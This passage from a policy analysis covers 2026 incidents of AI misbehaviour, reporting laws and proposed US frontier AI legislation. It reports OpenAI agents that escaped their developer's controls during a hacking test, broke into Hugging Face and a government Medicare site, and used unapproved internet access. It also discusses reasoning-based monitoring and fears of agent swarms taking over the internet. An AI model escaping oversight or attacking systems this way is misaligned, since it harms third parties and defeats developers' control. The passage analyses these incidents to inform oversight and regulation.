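The table is almost certainly incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that within days of the wiki report, outside researchers had traced the agents to twelve more websites. One of the researchers said the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period first described. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened.

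Many of the dates also depend on OpenAI's own account. It invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine the Hugging Face breach, but it set the terms. They had a few days on site, and their inquiry covered only about a week of events. The AI researcher David Krueger, quoted by Nolan, pointed out that such groups depend on a developer's goodwill for future access. Nobody independent has been able to check the whole published timeline, though this doesn't show that it is wrong.

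On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six earlier incidents. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need slightly more investigation within twelve. More complex cases go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains. This track includes cases that affect somebody outside the company. Publishing these too early could expose a weakness the victim has not yet fixed, but the slow track leaves the cases that matter most to outsiders without a deadline. The Medicare break-in was not among the six reports, although OpenAI had emailed the Australians six days earlier.

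### Would the law have required a report?

In the Medicare case, California's SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. The law's clause on models that deceive their developer does not apply either, because the controls the agent got past belonged to a government website. New York's RAISE Act also would not have covered the break-in.

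*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, along with those that did. The Medicare break-in is an incident under that definition. The American laws mostly cover events only after they have caused harm.

The European Code of Practice comes closer because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but officials might not call a breach serious when the victim rated its impact as low. The agent also ran on an internal model, which the AI Act may not cover if OpenAI had no plans to sell it.

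If the Code did apply, OpenAI's report would have been due by 17 August, since OpenAI knew by 12 August. That is 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia but 60 days after the break-in. A one-day deadline would have moved the due date only four days earlier. The report would have gone to European authorities, and the Code would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia.

The Hugging Face breach is a stronger candidate under both systems. The agents defeated OpenAI's own controls during a test of hacking skill that was not designed to see whether they would escape. A regulator could argue that this met California's clause on deception. OpenAI could reply that breaking through a barrier is different from deceiving the company, or that the incident did not show the materially higher risk of catastrophe that the clause requires. The second reply would be harder to defend because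 OpenAI had publicly called the incident a "warning shot". A cyberattack on another company is a fairly clear case under the European Code. The internal model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, copied some of the private data.

If the incident was reportable, the due date depends heavily on what counts as knowing. The table applies the three deadlines to three possible starting points. New York's deadline is only an illustration, because its law takes effect in 2027.

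| Starting point | California, 15 days | EU Code, 5 days | New York, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: first unapproved internet access, which a team noticed at about that time | 10 June | 31 May | 29 May |
| 5 July: OpenAI opens a security investigation | 20 July | 10 July | 8 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to the breach | 4 August | 25 July | 23 July |

If the deadlines were counted from the first starting point, every report would have been due before the agents reached Hugging Face on 11 July, whereas none would have been if they were counted from the last. OpenAI could defend the last date because nobody had yet been attacked in May and the people who saw the first signs did not understand them. Counting from that date, OpenAI met all three deadlines with days to spare when it went public on 21 July, although its staff had noticed something wrong about eight weeks earlier.

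The wiki incident is harder to fit into any of these laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that it was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm under the European Code. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, told Fortune that the American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". He wants legislators to expand them.

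### Why a deadline needs a duty to look

Wider definitions would bring more incidents into the reporting system, but they would not have made OpenAI discover the Medicare break-in sooner. A strict deadline could have removed most of the 29 days in which the company knew and had not told the agency, but it could not have shortened the 55 days before it knew. OpenAI found the break-in only because it reviewed old records, which a reporting deadline would not have required it to do.

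American health-privacy law deals with this by treating a data breach as discovered on the first day the hospital knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule for AI, the Medicare deadline might have started running in June, because OpenAI already had records of what the agent had done. A court would then have to decide how quickly a diligent developer should find one bad run among billions.

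A more direct rule would require developers to monitor every test and training run in which a capable model can use tools, keep the records, and have somebody respond to alarms. OpenAI has since adopted something like this for its own stronger models. For the most severe alarms, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An inspector could check whether the monitor was on and how long staff took to respond. Writing one method into the statute would be unwise, though, because OpenAI's monitoring relies largely on reading a model's reasoning, and the company found that the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

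False alarms would be a problem here too, but they would do less damage. A false alarm about an agent wastes some of the developer's computing time and delays an experiment, whereas one about a customer may send the police to an innocent person's home. This difference, along with the privacy objections, makes a duty to monitor agents inside the company easier to justify than a duty to screen every user.

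## Autumn 2026: companies ask for rules, and the objections that remain

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly asked legislators for disclosure laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs. In June Amodei wrote that such measures were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he now wanted compulsory tests and a government able to block dangerous models, which went further than President Trump's voluntary order of the same month.

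OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that June. It proposed evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably let the government buy only from companies that complied. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), all of these rely on methods that do not yet exist, such as ways to measure recursive self-improvement.

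Employees then put pressure on their companies. According to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 people, drawn from every American frontier company, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July. They asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support.

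On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by what OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

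Amodei thought the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that their governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

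### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei followed this with an outline for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, as well as at release. It would also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Tests and audits.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
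3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Capability thresholds.** An agency could stop the training or deployment of a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

In September Amodei had also considered a cap on the computation companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A cap would restrict careful and careless developers equally. But Diario TI notes that he gives no values for the thresholds, and the agency that set them would need the tests that OpenAI's blueprint also assumed.

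Under these rules an agency could stop a company from training a model even if no harm was imminent. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this close to a licence to train. It resembles what Sam Altman asked for in 2023, except that a company would need permission only if the agency stepped in. Amodei wants the law to define the procedure for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic has reason to care about this because the government suspended its models in June without publishing the evidence.

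He also wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas. In June, Anthropic had been more willing to accept federal preemption of state laws. He would leave existing liability law intact, so a company that followed the rules could still lose a lawsuit if it had failed to take reasonable care.

### The wait before a model helps build its successor

The speed limit is the most novel of the five principles. Amodei proposes an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. During the wait, the company could use the model for safety research but not to make future models more capable.

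Amodei accepts that companies have used AI for years to write code and filter data for later models. He wants a legal limit somewhere between this and full recursive self-improvement, which he says AI can't yet achieve but may soon. A wait before a new model could influence the next one would give people time to study it.

The delay to the next model would usually be shorter than the wait, because the company could keep working with its older model. Suppose the new model would multiply the speed of research by *r*. If the company has to wait *d* days, the delay is:

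Delay = d × (1 − 1/r)

If a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, the company spends 60 days at the old speed on work that would have taken 40 days with the model, so it loses 20 days.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old speed | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
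| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait is useful as a speed limit because it delays progress only slightly while people still do most of the research, and the delay grows towards the full length of the wait as AI takes over. The delay can never exceed that length, though, so the wait spaces out the steps towards full self-improvement but doesn't prevent any of them unless the agency keeps extending it.

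Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had said a few weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. In November METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the gain to AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Several generations of models produced that gain, so a single new model probably adds less, and the 14-day version may delay Anthropic's next model by less than a week.

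The rule would also be hard to write. If a 20 percent improvement counted as "significantly greater", a company could make two improvements of 15 percent, a total of 32 percent, without ever having to wait. The exemption for safety research is another gap, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher. Somebody inside the company would have to check what the model was working on, so the speed limit depends on the embedded evaluators.

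Anthropic announced larger voluntary steps on the same day. It had delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and said it would wait longer if that work was unfinished. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improved. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had withdrawn its pause pledge in February, and Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the new steps as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them.

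### OpenAI's limits and the White House Accord

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each successive threshold only by showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

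Parekh points out that OpenAI's essay includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. It relies on standards that the companies would agree among themselves. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules less than three months earlier, but no authority would enforce the essay's proposal, which is the company's most ambitious.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its four layers of control include the company's internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. An honest auditor could tell the directors that their staff had skipped a test, but the Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models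 to improve safety* describes the Accord as a commitment to "self-police", and contrasts it with Amodei's later call for mandatory tests and for risk assessments of models that companies use internally.

### Other companies, the president and investors

Amodei's September essay won quick support, most of it vague. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk backed no particular policy and that xAI had raised $20 billion to develop its AI faster.

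Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also agreed within hours, according to Parekh. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress, according to Constantin. Google's support for pacing in principle evidently did not stop it from continuing to use self-improvement, the practice Amodei most wanted to slow.

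Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed openly. He told the laboratories to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel, Freedom Bunker reports. Meta had done so itself when it delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but that decision does not bind other companies, or Meta the next time. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all the laboratories, also disagreed.

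In September, Trump dismissed the idea of pacing, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that if Amodei really believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. This is a fair challenge to Amodei's consistency, but it is irrelevant to whether the rules would work.

Investors seemed untroubled. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is weak evidence that shareholders would accept binding limits, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. The essay also contained other news that could have influenced investors. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software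 with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

### Why neither of two companies slows down alone

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Game theory offers a simple model of why companies in this position might want a rule they would not follow alone.

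Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 10 points. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 8 and the other gets 2. Racing also makes an accident more likely, and each company that races costs both of them 2 points in expected harm. The numbers are invented, but they give these results:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
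| **A slows down** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| **A races** | A 6, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 6 points by racing and 5 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 5 each if both had slowed down.

A promise doesn't solve this, because each company still gains a point by breaking it. A law can solve it if the expected penalty for racing is more than that point. If a regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 2 points. In a market worth $100 billion, that is $20 billion, or 20,000 times the largest fine for one violation of California's SB 53. A halt order is more practical than a fine that large, because it takes away the lead the company hoped to gain.

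The companies also have a legal reason to want a statute. Competitors who privately agree to delay their products may violate antitrust law, a risk they avoid if each is obeying the same statute. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

The companies compete again with every new model, so each could slow down for as long as it could see the others doing the same. OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity over time would help rivals follow its progress a little, but they would still have to trust its figures.

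Whether a law is needed depends on the size of the expected harm. If each racing company took more than 3 points from both companies instead of 2, slowing down would be the better choice even for a company acting alone. This is roughly the position of people who say that Anthropic and OpenAI should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, or "SURA". One of them, the Swedish mathematician Häggström, argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He evidently thinks the danger is lower, at a level where a common rule helps but stopping alone does not.

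The table also includes only the two companies. A disaster would mostly hurt other people, and a company that counts only its own losses may race even when the total harm is far greater than the profit. This is the usual argument for regulating any dangerous industry, and it applies whether or not the companies ask for regulation.

### The objection that limits would hand the lead to China

An American law could make A and B slow down together, but it would not bind a third company in Beijing. This is the most common objection to binding limits. Its strength depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and how quickly they would catch up under the limits.

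Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Other measures suggest a smaller gap. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 4 November, was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is poor evidence of overall ability, particularly for the unreleased models that matter most here, but it would be rash to assume a full year's lead.

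A waiting period would gradually use up this lead because the delay recurs with every generation. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait sets developers back 30 days, and a six-month lead lasts six generations. If each makes research ten times as fast, the wait sets them back 81 days, and the lead is gone after just over two generations. Both figures assume Chinese developers don't slow down and nothing else changes. The objection is therefore weak for now but would grow stronger as AI took over more of the research, which is also when a speed limit would matter most.

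Amodei's main reply is to slow China by other means. He would keep export controls on chips, tighten them through three bills before Congress, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. The United States has already issued new rules on such remote access, which led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, according to Diario TI. In September he also wanted stronger protection against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If Chinese developers learn by copying American models, slowing American development would also slow them.

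These measures leave large gaps. Chinese companies published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, and some cost American customers a thirtieth as much as domestic models. An American rule on training would not stop anyone from downloading the Chinese models. If a Chinese open model reaches a dangerous ability six months after an American one, American limits mainly give defenders those six months to prepare.

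China does regulate AI, and in one respect more strictly than the United States. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The South China Morning Post reported that rules on services that imitate human interaction followed in July 2026. Chinese developers have kept up their pace under these rules, so a review before release does not necessarily cripple an industry. But the 2023 measures mostly concern political content, exempt models not offered to the Chinese public, and place no limit on training or recursive self-improvement.

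An agreement between the two countries would answer the objection most directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, with verification because neither side trusts the other. No agreement that ambitious is close. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better than waiting for an international deal.

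The China objection also applies to some limits much more than others. It is strongest against a long halt in training that binds only American companies. Embedded evaluators and incident reports barely slow a company down. Better security can protect the American lead, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets months of work at once. Anthropic says its own delay is partly meant to prevent such theft.

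### Whether the companies are writing rules for themselves

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, accuses Amodei of inviting regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. In his view, rules that only companies with large legal teams can follow let the leaders "close the club behind them", as Freedom Bunker paraphrases him. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

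Amodei's outline would exempt small companies, so Argil would probably never have to follow it. The objection is stronger for a challenger that reaches the frontier, such as a laboratory that publishes its model weights. Such a laboratory would face rules that its larger competitors had helped to write, and it might have to stop publishing its weights to comply.

The waiting period is poorly suited to protecting a leader, however. If one company is three months ahead, a 90-day wait gives its rivals time to catch up. The wait would suit a company that feared it was falling behind, and some of Anthropic's critics think Anthropic is such a company. Whether the rule would benefit Anthropic therefore depends on its position in the race, which could change before Congress passes anything.

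Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, made a more damaging criticism. He called Amodei's essay very good but said Anthropic should be judged on what it does. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. Common Dreams reports that the draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. In the essay, written weeks later, Amodei asks for minimum federal standards and for the power to stop a training run before harm is imminent.

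Le Pogam fears that Anthropic will get strict rules that only it can afford, while Bullock thinks the company wants weak rules that prevent anyone from passing strict ones. Either kind of rule would favour the incumbents, but the October draft is evidence for Bullock's view.

Bullock goes too far when he says that everything in Anthropic's lobbying record fits a company that wants as little oversight as possible. Anthropic supported SB 53 and has funded a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards, although it was more equivocal about SB 1047. OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its essay, because the company opposed SB 1047 and Brockman helped fund the group that campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor.

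As a test, Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong federal bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it. He predicts that the company will oppose it, and says he would love to be wrong. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities, but no bill yet exists to test his promise or Bullock's prediction.

### Critics who want much stricter limits

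Others object that the proposals would do too little even if Congress adopted all of them. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, said the waiting periods were too short and would let the industry get "dangerously close" to full recursive self-improvement. He said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

Häggström assumes that AI would escape human control six generations after self-improvement takes off. Anthropic's 14-day waits would then add only 6 × 14 = 84 days, even if all work stopped during each wait. On the same assumptions, the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. That is close to the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. But work would continue during the waits, so the real gain would be smaller. If each model only doubled the speed of research, the gain would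 be half as large.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, supports most of the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies in practice. A company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports with a document that revealed little. He says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for complying with SB 53 and a separate one for its actual policy.

The deepest criticism is of judging models one at a time. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that this will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They say companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Progressive legislators such as Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders therefore want to pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently.

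A pause on all advanced training avoids the problem of judging individual models, but it also stops safe ones. A permanent ban on AI that people can't control would require an official to decide which models are beyond control, probably before anyone had built them.

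## The bills before Congress: who could halt a model, and on what grounds

Several bills before Congress in late 2026 would let a federal official stop a dangerous model. They differ over which official could act, at what stage, and how much that official must show first. None had become law by late November. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will expire and have to be reintroduced.

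### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft's frontier rules applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and earned at least $500 million a year. The draft would also have blocked for three years any state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models.

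Responses to the draft focused mostly on that moratorium. Two technology trade associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, criticised its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

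The sponsors then split up the draft. Bills on subjects such as research cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

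The sponsors' text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** have also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. They must follow a published safety framework that meets federal minimum standards, and hire an outside auditor every year.
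- **Very large frontier developers** have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. They must also hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

Because spending counts toward the tiers, a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and earned $60 million would have to publish a framework, but would not face the heavier duties of California's SB 53. Commerce Department officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, as DeepSeek's work suggested they might, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

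The bill would also close a gap in the state laws by requiring developers to report the theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody had been hurt.

### What the verifiers would judge

An Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its own rules, while a verification organisation under the FRONTIER Act would decide whether those rules and the company's practices were adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months and examine models the company used only internally.

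Under this standard, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to produce $5 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes, but at 1 percent the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. The result changes at 0.5 percent, and no existing test can measure such a probability to within a factor of ten. The standard also lets benefits to a company's customers offset a risk to people who never use the model.

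A bad verdict would not stop the model. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would address the problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on the plan. The bill does not itself require corrections, but it directs the Commerce Department to write rules on when they are mandatory. The verifier would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary only if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk", and it would have 72 hours to do so.

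### How an emergency order would work

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that presents such a risk. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart", meaning that it mostly makes companies reveal information, but one with "a big stick attached". The secretary could use that power against any frontier developer, whatever its revenue:

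1. The secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary decides in writing that there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The department must decide the case within 30 days of the request, show the company the information behind the order, and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it.
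3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. Before it lapses, the secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding. This lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The company can then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

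A company could therefore have to wait 45 days before any judge reviewed the order, unless it argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in June after 18 days, so on the bill's timetable that dispute would have ended before a court could hear it. But Anthropic would have received the government's preliminary reasons with the order, and congressional committees would have had a copy within three days.

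The grounds are broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Its definition of a catastrophic risk is close to the one in California's SB 53, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. The risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the bill covers a present risk of a disaster that could be years away. A company would reply that Congress must have meant something by "imminent". The secretary also does not have to weigh the model's benefits, so could suspend a model that a licensed verifier had just found acceptable.

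The bill would also bar anyone in the federal government, including the president, from limiting a frontier model on these grounds by any other means. This responds to the complaint that officials improvised in June, but its effect depends on the reason officials give. An export control might still be lawful if the Commerce Department said it was worried about foreign military users. The company would then have to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason, which would be difficult if officials explained as little as they did to Anthropic.

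Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day. The largest companies could afford that, so the criminal penalty for wilful violations, up to 10 years in prison, is probably the stronger deterrent. An order would normally cover later models that the company trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so that the company couldn't pass the same abilities to a model with a new name.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June draft's but has no expiry date. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of the preemption. States could not require a licence either, because the clause covers official approvals. But a simple ban on releasing an unreasonably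 dangerous model, like the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, does not fall into any of these categories. States might therefore still be able to pass such a ban, even though it is much stricter than the laws they could lose.

The changes won over some critics. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

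### The other proposals

Anthropic shared a draft bill privately with members of Congress. It has the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act but makes a halt harder to obtain. To halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on that scale. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. These terms are from the draft as of 5 November, before Amodei published his outline.

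Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would make President Trump's voluntary review compulsory. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but it also means that an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined.

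Two proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of theirs on 19 November and were still writing the bill. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. It would also let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" and let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act, part of a plan he released in July, is mainly about testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process for testing and verifying models, and the act would prohibit software designed to get around models' safety controls.

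Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use those means after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Lieu says in *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, published by his office, that he wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for this. Developers would find it difficult to keep the means to shut down a model with published weights.

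Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) in September. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans another bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until Congress puts other safeguards in place. According to Crowell & Moring, his plan as of 18 November included criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

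The table compares these proposals as they stood in November. A dash marks a point that neither the sponsors' announcements nor the accounts by Baker Botts, MeriTalk and Crowell & Moring cover.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | American AI Security Act | SAFE AI Act outline (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Most powerful frontier models | "Covered" foundation models, under Commerce rules | Frontier models | Most advanced systems | Superintelligence; advanced AI in development |
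| Stage controlled | Development, internal use, release | Release and use | Release, and deployment after major changes | – | Operation | Development and release |
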